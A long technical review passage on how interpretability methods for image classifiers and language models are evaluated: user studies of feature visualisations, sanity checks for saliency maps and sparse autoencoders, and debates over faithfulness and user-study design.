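Many natural cues are hard to depict as a single object. Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removed pieces of an image one at a time and recorded how the output of several classifiers changed. For many images in some classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, things outside the object strongly influenced the output, such as watermarks and backgrounds. Networks with the same architecture but different training differed substantially in how much they relied on such cues. *UNBOX* (2026) describes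 a classifier that recognised daisies partly by the vegetation behind them, and another that predicted a space bar in typical typing scenes whether or not the key was visible.

These cues are also more plausible than most planted ones. Daisies grow among other plants, so people may guess without any tool that a network uses the vegetation, or they may see the vegetation highlighted and find nothing wrong. Sand dunes behind every Newfoundland are harder to guess but easier to recognise as a fault. A tool's success rate with planted cues could therefore overestimate or underestimate its success rate with natural ones.

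A success with a planted cue is still valuable because it shows that a tool can reveal something true about a network to someone who didn't already know it. A failure is harder to interpret. If people miss a strong, visible cue with a tool's help, they will probably miss a weaker one of the same kind, but the tool may still help them find other faults. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how far a failure on their test counts against a tool.

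Researchers could test more realistic faults by measuring natural cues first, as Kang did, and then asking participants to find them. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) partly does this. Its participants looked at visual concepts that one classifier had learned by itself and marked those that didn't focus on the right object. For a second classifier, the researchers added some potentially irrelevant concepts to the list. But the instructions explained the problem with the example of a network that associates wolves with snow, so participants knew what kind of fault to look for. They also only had to judge whether a concept was relevant to the object, which people can often do without knowing how much the network depends on that concept.

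## Feature visualisations: can people predict what activates a unit?

An ordinary trained network has no planted cue to score people's answers against. Researchers can still use a unit's measured activations as ground truth for a narrower question, which is whether a picture of the unit helps people predict which images will activate it. A group based mostly in Tübingen, Germany, ran a series of experiments on this question, testing feature visualisation in the form that Olah and colleagues had popularised.

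### From noise to a legible picture

Feature visualisation works by a search known as activation maximisation. Starting from noise $x_0$, the software repeatedly computes how quickly the unit's activation $a$ changes as each pixel changes, and moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \nabla_x a(x_t)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A gradient saliency map displays the same kind of quantity, but here the software uses it to redraw the image, hundreds or thousands of times.

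Without further constraints, the search usually ends in something like television static. Many fine, high-contrast patterns activate a unit strongly but mean nothing to people, and the search finds them easily. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, describe the usual remedy, which is to subtract a penalty:

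$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

Here $R$ is a regulariser, a function that is large for unnatural images, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. A simple regulariser adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2$$

Static gets a very high penalty because its neighbouring pixels differ greatly. Setting $\lambda$ to zero brings the static back, while a huge $\lambda$ makes the best image a single flat colour, which has no penalty and shows nothing. Values in between can produce recognisable shapes, but the penalty also suppresses real edges. Olah and colleagues instead built the image from coarse and fine waves, boosted the coarse ones, and looked for images that still activate the unit after small shifts, rotations and changes of scale.

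Whether a picture is legible therefore depends on the researchers' settings as well as on the unit. Fel and colleagues point out that this problem is worse when a second network, trained to generate realistic images, produces the pictures, because nobody can then separate the second network's contribution from that of the network under study.

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how much people can learn from feature visualisations about Inception V1, an image classifier used in much of the earlier work on feature visualisation. Each unit they tested was a whole channel, measured by its average activation.

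In each trial of the first set, participants saw nine synthetic images that strongly activated a unit and nine that pushed its activation as low as possible. They also saw two photographs, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom. They picked the photograph they thought activated the unit and rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then the computer showed the right answer. In the second set, photographs replaced the synthetic images. In the third, participants saw only the two photographs they had to choose between.

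The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 units. With no reference images, accuracy was close to 50%, which is chance. With synthetic images it was 82 ± 4%, and with natural ones 92 ± 2% (± two standard errors). The researchers had intended the natural images as a simple baseline for judging the synthetic ones. Participants were also more confident with natural images, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

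This result supports a claim about the network as well as one about people. The researchers scored every answer against a measured activation. Each unit appeared only once per condition in the main trials, so participants couldn't learn the answer for a particular unit from the feedback. The rise from 50% to 82% must therefore come from the reference images, so the images contain some true information about what activates the unit. The study doesn't show that the unit affects any prediction, because the researchers didn't switch it off to see whether the output changed.

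One objection is that natural reference images have an unfair advantage when the test images are natural too. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural images. They added that supporters of synthetic images see the freedom to depart from nature as a strength, because it supposedly isolates what a unit responds to. Both points are reasonable, but participants may still have succeeded with photographs by spotting general similarities of colour or scenery.

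### Experts, lay people and hand-picked units

A second experiment, with 10 experts and 13 lay people, covered 80 units. The researchers told the lay people that the activating images were a computer program's "favorite images." Lay people did about as well as experts (p = 0.44), which the researchers hadn't expected. The groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but people don't need to know what a convolutional network is to do the task.

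This experiment also varied the number of reference images. With a single activating image, participants were right in 73% of trials when the image was natural and about 65% when it was synthetic. With nine images from each end of the activation range, accuracy rose to 91% for natural images and 72% for synthetic ones.

Critics of feature visualisation had suspected that published pictures show unusually clear units. To test this, the researchers hand-picked nine of the 45 units in the first experiment, seven from a selection that Olah and colleagues had published and two of their own choosing. Accuracy was slightly higher for these units than for random ones, but the difference was significant only when the researchers pooled the results for synthetic and natural images (p = 0.035). Hand-picking probably makes the method look a little better than it is, but it can't account for most of the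 82%.

### Ten people, 450 answers and 30 opinions

The NeuralVis study also had ten participants, but each student contributed only unscored marks and some comments. Here each participant gave 45 scored answers per condition, for a total of 450 per condition. Even one person's results are informative, because someone guessing would get 37 or more of the 45 right (82%) only about once in 130,000 attempts.

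Averages from only ten participants are precise only if the participants score similarly, and on this task they did. The reported error for synthetic images implies that their scores had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Chance alone would produce nearly that much variation on 45 questions if everyone were equally good. All ten also worked under every condition, so a participant who was generally good at the task would raise all the averages, not just one.

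Before the main trials, the same ten people saw synthetic and natural images for three hand-picked units and rated, from −100 to +100, how intuitive the synthetic images were as an explanation of the natural ones. The 30 ratings varied widely from person to person and averaged near neutral. More ratings per person wouldn't have helped much, because the participants disagreed with each other. An average of ten such opinions is a poor guide to what other people would think, and there was no correct answer to check the ratings against.

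In the second experiment, participants gave these ratings before and after the main trials, and the ratings rose significantly for only one of the three units. In interviews, people described some synthetic images as intuitive and others as matching no concept they knew, and a few found the synthetic images exhausting. These impressions alone would not have shown that the pictures helped, or by how much.

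However, running many trials per person doesn't show that the results will hold for other people or units. In the second experiment, accuracy with nine synthetic images from each end fell from 82% to 72%, far outside the original margin of 4 points, while accuracy with natural images barely changed. The margin describes the uncertainty for similar people looking at similar units, and 45 units is a tiny share of the network's roughly seven thousand.

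In the interviews, a few participants said that if they could easily spot the photograph that didn't activate the unit, they chose the other one. A control in a 2026 study of vision transformers later showed that people can solve the two-image task by elimination. A correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee that someone knows what activates the unit. Borowski and colleagues wrote that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and couldn't say how the participants had done it.

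### Covering part of one photograph

A participant who wrongly concludes that a unit responds to dogs' faces, when it actually responds to dogs' eyes, will still correctly choose a photograph of a dog over one of a truck. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that can expose this mistake. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a grey or coloured square hiding a different part, and chose the copy they thought activated the unit more.

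In the instructions' example trial, the nine reference images contain bird-like shapes, and the photograph shows a bird, a dog and some water. A square covers the bird in one copy of the photograph and the dog in the other. If the unit responds to birds, covering the bird should lower its activation a lot and covering the dog should hardly change it, so the right answer is the copy with the hidden dog. The researchers placed these squares by hand to make the example easy. In the real trials, they tried every position for the square and used the two that gave the lowest and highest activation.

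This is a stronger test than matching images because participants have to predict the effect of an intervention. The copies show the same scene in the same colours, so participants can't rely on an overall resemblance to the reference images and have to know which part of the scene matters. The test should also favour synthetic images, if their supporters are right that they isolate the cause of an activation. Photographs of dogs' eyes, by contrast, nearly always include the rest of the face.

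The researchers recruited 323 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed responses from 50 in each of five conditions after checking for inattention. Everyone answered 18 main questions, each about a different unit.

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
| Nine photographs | 66 to 67% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 66 to 67% |
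| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66 to 67% |
| None | 60% |

People who saw synthetic reference images were right 67% of the time, 17 points above chance. People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, so the synthetic images added only about 7 points, or roughly one more correct answer out of 18. The people without references must have used something in the photograph itself. The researchers tested two rules that need no information about the unit: choose the copy in which the main object is less hidden, or choose the copy whose square covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky. Each was right about 63% of the time. Without the no-reference condition, most of the accuracy these rules can produce would have been mistaken for understanding of the unit.

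The 7 points are still a real benefit, since participants did significantly better in every condition with references than in the one without. But the study found no advantage for synthetic images over photographs, even on a task where synthetic images should have had one. This result also casts some doubt on the large advantage of photographs in the earlier task. If photographs had given people a much better idea of what activates a unit, they should have helped more here too. Part of their earlier advantage probably came from general resemblance between photographs.

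Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, because the two lead researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better. Some of the questions may have been too hard. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, but in some trials the effects were similar. Every square was also 40% of the image's width, often too large to isolate a small detail such as an eye. The study therefore doesn't show how well people would predict an intervention with a larger or more precise effect.

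Before this experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues had checked whether the older task worked online. They gave it to 260 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original one. The advantage of photographs held up, but accuracy with synthetic images fell again:

| Participants | Task | No references | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts | Two photographs | Near 50% | 82% | 92% |
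| 23 experts and lay people | Two photographs | Not tested | 72% | 91% |
| 260 online workers | Two photographs | Not tested | 65% | 84% |
| 250 online workers | Two squares | 60% | 67% | 66 to 67% |

These experiments used different units, so the decline is not entirely due to differences between kinds of people. But the ranking of natural above synthetic images in the first task is more reliable than the 82% figure.

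### Nine networks and less extreme images

All of these results come from one network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks, including Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet). The largest had 89 million parameters, about 13 times as many as GoogLeNet, and two had been trained on 400 million images. The researchers tested 84 randomly chosen units in each network, and 30 people answered for each unit under each condition.

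With natural reference images, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Synthetic images helped less for all seven networks the researchers tried them on. The researchers didn't try them on the two vision transformers, a newer type of network, because they didn't think any existing method of generating the images was sound enough for these networks. Units were no easier to predict in larger or more accurate networks.

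Participants' confidence was also a less reliable sign of accuracy with synthetic images. Confident answers were more often right than unconfident ones for almost all the networks when participants saw photographs, but for two networks at most when they saw synthetic images. Someone using synthetic images to explore a network would therefore have trouble telling which of their interpretations to trust.

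Until this point, participants had chosen between photographs from the extreme ends of each unit's activation range. For two of the networks, the researchers also tested slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile. These still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the dataset does, but accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic reference images and dropped sharply with natural ones.

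People who had seen a unit's most activating images couldn't reliably predict its response to images that ranked only slightly lower, so the 80% is not good evidence that a label such as "responds to birds" describes everything the unit does. The researchers checked whether moderate activations might form a separate group with a different cause, but activations tapered off smoothly from a single peak. The evidence best supports the claim that people can often recognise what a unit's few most activating images have in common.

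### Replacing the participants

Testing every unit in GoogLeNet this way would cost about $25,000, so researchers have tried to predict the results without people. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) gave a program the same test in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. The program compared each of the two photographs with the nine activating reference images and chose the one with the closest match. For early layers of one network, its choices agreed moderately well with people's, scoring up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed less well for later layers.

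The program had no information about the unit except the images it was comparing. If comparing images can reproduce some of people's choices, then people's accuracy partly measures how similar a unit's activating images look, which is useful to know but weaker than understanding what the unit computes.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, later developed an automatic score for single units that correlates well with the human results. An earlier version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, also reports a new experiment with people that tested the score's predictions. Charts from their laboratory, the Brendel Group, show that the score reproduces the ranking of the networks in the 2023 data. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended this order of work, with experiments on people first and a computed proxy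 afterwards. The proxy can replace participants on this task, but it can't be better evidence of understanding than the task itself.

### More natural-looking pictures

Another response to the poor results was to improve the pictures. Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, uses the fact that any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). People recognise objects mostly by phase. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes $r$ at their average over natural images, which prevents static, and searches only over the phases $\varphi$:

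$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; a\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. The full method also crops the image and adds noise at random during the search.

Fel and colleagues tested the pictures with the two-square task on three networks. In a pilot with 42 people, participants who saw no pictures got 83% right. One of the squares was often on the background, which made the answer obvious. For the main study, the researchers put that square on another object or another part of the same object.

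The main study analysed 174 people. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high with MACO pictures as without pictures, or twice as high when the less important areas of the MACO pictures were faded out. Olah and colleagues' method raised the odds by about 30%, which wasn't statistically significant. Fel and colleagues concluded that this method doesn't help people understand deeper networks, but that goes too far, because a 30% increase in the odds would raise accuracy from 60% to 66%, almost exactly the benefit the 2021 experiment found. The study more plausibly confirms a small benefit from the older method and a larger one from MACO.

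However, the units in this study were all outputs, each standing for a class such as broccoli or peacock. A participant who recognises broccoli in the picture only has to choose the copy with more visible broccoli. The word "broccoli" might have worked just as well as the picture, but the study did not test this. Output units at least directly affect the prediction, which the Tübingen group's experiments never established for units inside the network. But the class each output unit stands for is already known, so people have less need of a picture.

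*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes real images that belong to a class or strongly activate an inner unit, records how their activations are distributed across several layers, and adjusts a synthetic image until its distributions match. This replaces the search for the highest activation. For inner units, the method also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen unit, so that grass behind a bird, for example, doesn't end up in the visualisation of a beak detector.

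In one study, 58 people rated how well the pictures fitted a given word, and how well pictures of inner units fitted photographs that activated those units. VITAL did best on both. The second comparison is close to circular, because VITAL builds its pictures to resemble such photographs inside the network. In a more demanding third part, participants described a picture of a class in their own words, without any hint, and a language model scored how close the description was to the true class name. VITAL also did clearly better on this part, which is decent evidence that people can recognise what its pictures show.

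In a second study, 42 people did the two-square task. For nine inner units, they were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with Olah and colleagues' method. That is 6, 14 and 16 wrong answers out of 126, so VITAL's lead over MACO could be luck. Olah and colleagues' method had scored 20 points lower in 2021, which suggests that the questions were much easier this time. Görgün and colleagues report no condition without visualisations, so we can't tell how much of the 95% came from looking at the test images alone.

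These studies did not compare MACO or VITAL with natural photographs, although photographs had worked at least as well as synthetic images in all the Tübingen group's experiments. The omission matters most for VITAL, because it needs a set of real images to start from, and users could look at those instead.

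## When a helpful picture misdescribes the network

Someone can use a feature visualisation to pick the right photograph and still misunderstand how the network recognises it. Three of the researchers behind the Tübingen experiments examined this problem with two colleagues in *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). The paper first shows that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations depict almost anything, even the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on photographs falls by less than half a percentage point. Few developers have a reason to alter a network this way, so the paper's tests on unaltered networks matter more.

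### Following a picture through the layers

If a visualisation of Inception V1's output unit for "cat" shows what makes the network classify an image as a cat, it should activate many of the same inner units, such as those for fur or paws, as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues tested output units because, unlike inner units, each one stands for a known class.

They made ten visualisations for each of ten randomly chosen classes. At each layer, they measured how similar the activations for two images were, using a rank correlation, which is high when the same units are strongly active for both. They did this for visualisations paired with photographs of the same class ($r_{\text{vis}}$), for pairs of photographs from the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$) and for pairs from different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$). They then rescaled the result:

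$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

A score of 1 means the cat visualisation resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges. They are more worried by the mismatch in later layers, where units supposedly respond to parts of objects. They conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images.

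That conclusion is a little too strong. The correlation compares activations position by position, with up to 802,816 numbers per layer. Visualisations often repeat a motif all over the picture, while photographs of any class tend to have one object near the middle. So a visualisation could activate the right channels in the wrong places and still score 0. Comparing each channel's average activation would help to show whether the channels differ or only the positions.

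Another possibility is that any unusual image would fail the comparison. To check this, Geirhos and colleagues used two other sets of photographs, one of which contains none of the classes the network knows. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class from these sets still resembled each other far more than visualisations resembled ordinary photographs. But this check compares unfamiliar photographs with each other, and a closer parallel would compare unusual images with ordinary photographs of the same class, such as drawings of cats with photographs of cats.

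The experiment is good evidence that visualisations produce unusual activations through most of this network. It is weaker evidence that they depict the wrong features, and it doesn't cover inner units, which most visualisation tools display.

Passing the test wouldn't prove much either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always showed cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, even though the cow doesn't affect the unit. Photographs that strongly activate a unit pass automatically, because the network processes them like any other photograph.

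### What the extremes reveal about the middle

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better method of finding highly activating images could solve the problem. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1. The user sees the images with the lowest and highest activations, knows both values, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, and may use any rule to predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$.

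They proved that for any rule and any unit, there is a possible unit with the same two images on which the rule's largest error is at least

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

The user could guarantee an error no larger than this by ignoring the images and always predicting the halfway value.

The proof needs only very simple functions. Suppose that an "image" is a single number between 0 and 1, and consider two units:

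$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\, 2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\, 2x)$$

Both are lowest at $x = 0$ and highest at $x = 1$. But $f_1$ stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then climbs, while $f_2$ climbs immediately and has reached 1 by $x = 0.5$. Any single prediction of the activation at $x = 0.5$ is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them, and the user can't tell whether the activation there is closer to the top or the bottom of the range.

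The theorem covers neural networks in general, including those that fit some dataset as well as possible. Users get a full guarantee only if they already know the function is extremely simple, such as a straight line with a single input.

This worst-case result doesn't show how often training produces such misleading units, so it is compatible with people's above-chance accuracy in the Tübingen experiments. Geirhos and colleagues reply that every unit people predict well has a possible twin that they would predict badly, and that nobody knows how to tell the two apart in advance. But the twin may never arise in a network trained on photographs. If such twins were as common as the units people predict well, people's average accuracy would have been about 50%. The worry is more realistic for moderate activations, where accuracy fell close to chance.

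The theorem gives no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images, since it extends to a unit's most activating photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also looked for signs that simpler units are easier for people to interpret. For 84 units in Inception V1, they measured how sharply the direction of the search changed from one step to the next. People were more accurate on units with smaller changes at the start of the search (a correlation of −0.36 between angle and accuracy). A second measure, of how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02). They rightly call the evidence preliminary.

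### Saliency maps for networks that have learned nothing

A cruder test of a display is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether the display changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of an image classifier with random numbers in 17 steps, working back from the output, and recomputed its saliency maps after each step. They also trained smaller networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images.

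Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomised. Maps from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values at each layer during the backward pass, hardly changed even when every weight was random. For a network trained on shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps still marked most of the digit as important.

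Integrated Gradients, which failed to alert participants in the 2020 dog study, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks were given random weights, but the pattern of positive and negative values was scrambled almost immediately. The method multiplies an averaged gradient by the image's pixel values, so the image shows through even when the gradient is close to noise.

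Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no neural network. Outlines are easy to read, so participants in a user study might rate such maps highly. But if a map looks the same for a trained and an untrained network, participants can't learn from it what training changed.

Other researchers dispute what failing this test means. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so accurate maps for a trained and a random network might both highlight it. They designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, they combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random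 one.

This is a good answer to the claim that guided backpropagation ignores what a network has learned. But for an ordinary photograph with one central object, the map may still look the same whether or not the network has learned anything, so it is poor evidence about that network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to ranking methods by how much their maps change when network layers are randomised. They proved that random-noise maps score close to the best possible on a common measure of change, so the measure favours methods with noisy maps. They also pointed out that randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so an accurate map should ignore the lake both before and after randomisation.

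They then ran a different test, blurring parts of the image and checking whether the output changed most where the map was brightest. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP, the method Alqaraawi and colleagues used, clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Two tests without participants could therefore lead a researcher to opposite conclusions about which saliency method to choose.

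The randomisation test is still useful for finding problems, but passing it is very weak evidence, because a map of random noise would pass too. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, modified existing methods so that their maps change more under randomisation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes maps that changed a lot under randomisation and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

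*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites both the 2018 tests and Geirhos and colleagues as evidence that compelling pictures can be only weakly related to a network's computation. The replies suggest that, for saliency maps, this depends on the method and the image.

### Good labels for a random language model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a similar check to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights.

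They then had another language model interpret 100 entries from each SAE. The model read passages that activated an entry and wrote a short explanation of what the entry responds to. It then used the explanation to decide whether the tokens marked in a set of passages were the ones that activated the entry. This is forward prediction with a language model in place of a human participant.

In the largest model, the scores were similar for the trained and random versions. A control in which every token got fresh random numbers each time it appeared scored close to chance. This suggests that the high scores arise because, even in a random network, a word such as "river" starts from the same numbers each time, so an SAE can find an entry that responds to it. Consistent with this, the entries from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while entries in later layers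 of the trained models responded to a wider variety.

The explanations of the random network may still have been correct. If an entry responds to "river", then "responds to the word river" is a correct explanation, and Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE may accurately describe the simple computation of a random network. But their result shows that a high score doesn't establish that the network learned the feature in training and uses it. That inference would also be unsafe if people had made the predictions.

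Other results do show a gap between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues in which a similar kind of score clearly separated trained from random single-layer models, and they found a larger gap in their own smallest models. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Chess concepts such as a fork may not line up with single tokens as many language concepts do. High scores for random networks are therefore a problem in some settings, and researchers can check whether the problem affects theirs by including a random network for comparison.

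In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each entry is active, and a decoder, which gives each entry a direction in activation space. In their baselines, they fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from random starting points.

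| Test | Fully trained SAE | Baseline with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts in single entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing specific facts in the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damning than they look, at least for the baseline with limited movement. That baseline matched the trained SAE on interpretability, but it could still learn a great deal. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with any target perpendicular to the starting point. By comparison, two random directions in the study's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

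Their experiment with invented data is harder to dismiss. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and gave each SAE a dictionary with one entry per feature. All four types of SAE reconstructed about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones. The fourth recovered 43%, and nearly all the features when they were equally common. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations fairly well with a dictionary that is mostly wrong.

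### Does scoring people's predictions avoid the problem?

None of these tests asked people for their opinion, which is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's position in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. In their view, human judgement measures plausibility and should play no part in evaluating faithfulness.

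The argument is a sound objection to ratings, because a participant who has seen only the coloured line in the digit example cannot know that the network is responding to a speck in the corner. In a forward prediction task, however, participants don't have to judge the explanation. They predict what the network will do, and the researchers score those predictions against what it does.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject users' performance as evidence, and this argument is harder to answer. They imagine a heatmap over a text that marks random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with marked punctuation and make better decisions, even though the heatmap misrepresents which words mattered to the model.

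Yet the same paper lists forward prediction as a way to test whether an explanation matches the model's decisions. In the paper's version, people see an input and its explanation, then predict the output. A small change to the paper's example would let a false explanation pass this test. Suppose the heatmap marks content words whenever the model answers "yes" and punctuation whenever it answers "no". After some practice with feedback, people would predict every answer correctly from the heatmap, even though the explanation it gives is false.

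The cheat works because the heatmap comes from the same answer that people have to predict, so it can encode that answer. Researchers can prevent this by showing explanations only for other inputs, because a code for "yes" or "no" on those inputs doesn't help people predict the answer for a new one. Alqaraawi and colleagues did this with their saliency maps. The Tübingen group's participants likewise saw pictures of a unit and then made predictions about new photographs.

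An explanation can still lead to correct predictions for the wrong reason. In the digit example, a display that highlights the strokes of a 7 and one that highlights the speck will both help people predict "7" when the image contains both. Studies should therefore use test images for which the two displays suggest different answers, such as a 7 without the speck or a 3 with the speck added. If people with the speck display predict the network's answers to these images better than people with no display, this is evidence that the display contains true information about what the network responds to, whatever people think of it.

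So Jacovi and Goldberg's argument counts against ratings and many decision tasks, but not against a well-designed prediction task. But even in such a task, people might predict an output unit perfectly from a visualisation that produces unusual activations in the middle layers. To test claims about those layers, researchers would have to ask participants about them, for instance which of two units will lower the score more when switched off. And if people predict badly, the display may still be accurate, like the table of 256 products that nobody could use.

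Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep proving that methods are not perfectly faithful, since any explanation that simplifies a model will be wrong somewhere. The theorem by Geirhos and colleagues is this kind of proof. Jacovi and Goldberg instead want measures of how faithful a method is, for which models and inputs. Prediction tasks suit this aim because they give graded answers, such as that a set of pictures helps with a unit's most activating photographs but hardly at all with slightly less extreme ones.

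### Who should run user studies

Two recent position papers disagree about how much weight to give tests without human participants. In *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 papers that included user studies. They found that most lacked reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations, and bore little resemblance to real users and settings. They want better user studies and less reliance on functional evaluation, meaning scores computed without participants, because they believe the purpose of explainable AI is to serve society's needs.

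This is good advice for anyone who claims that a tool helps people. For claims about a network's internals, doing less functional evaluation would be a mistake. A larger or better-controlled study of people choosing photographs would not have revealed the mismatch in the middle layers of Inception V1. But the conflicting rankings of saliency methods give reason not to trust any single computed score, and Pičulin and colleagues' complaint about missing baselines applies to such scores as much as to user studies.

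Moshkovitz and colleagues also want more evaluation with people that measures performance on a task, not whether users find an explanation plausible, satisfying or faithful. They treat faithfulness as a separate requirement that is usually necessary but rarely sufficient. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 23.5% either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44.1% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.

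Their criticism is aimed mainly at methods presented as useful to someone. They exempt research on model internals done mainly for scientific understanding, but they counted it in their survey, which makes their finding that only 11% of papers included a user study harder to interpret. About 19% of the papers were on mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal computations, and 31% were on explanations based on concepts, including SAEs. Srinivas, one of the paper's lead authors, confirms in a 2026 blog post, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, that the survey included papers simply because they were self-described explainability or interpretability research. User studies are probably more common among the papers they want to change.

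Even an appropriate user study may find no benefit because the task didn't allow for any. In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman proposes that researchers first calculate how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the information in each case. If the possible gain is small, researchers can conclude little about the explanation from a disappointing result. She also points out that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from a heatmap computed from an input and a prediction they already have. Such a heatmap can only help people who would otherwise miss some of that information, so its benefit depends on the user.

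The exemption for research on internals would work better if it depended on what a paper claims rather than on its main goal. A paper that claims only that a unit responds to fur needs tests on the network, but a user study is optional. Zhang and colleagues claimed that NeuralVis can assist developers, so they also needed evidence about developers, even though the tool displays a network's internals.

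## Six vision transformers: where a feature fires and what it means

A few participants in Borowski and colleagues' two-photograph task said they had worked by elimination. If the reference images with the lowest activations all show corn, for example, a participant can rule out the test photograph that also shows corn. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how often people succeed without useful reference images. They then built two tasks with no wrong photograph to rule out, and used them to compare six vision transformers.

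### Right answers from uninformative images

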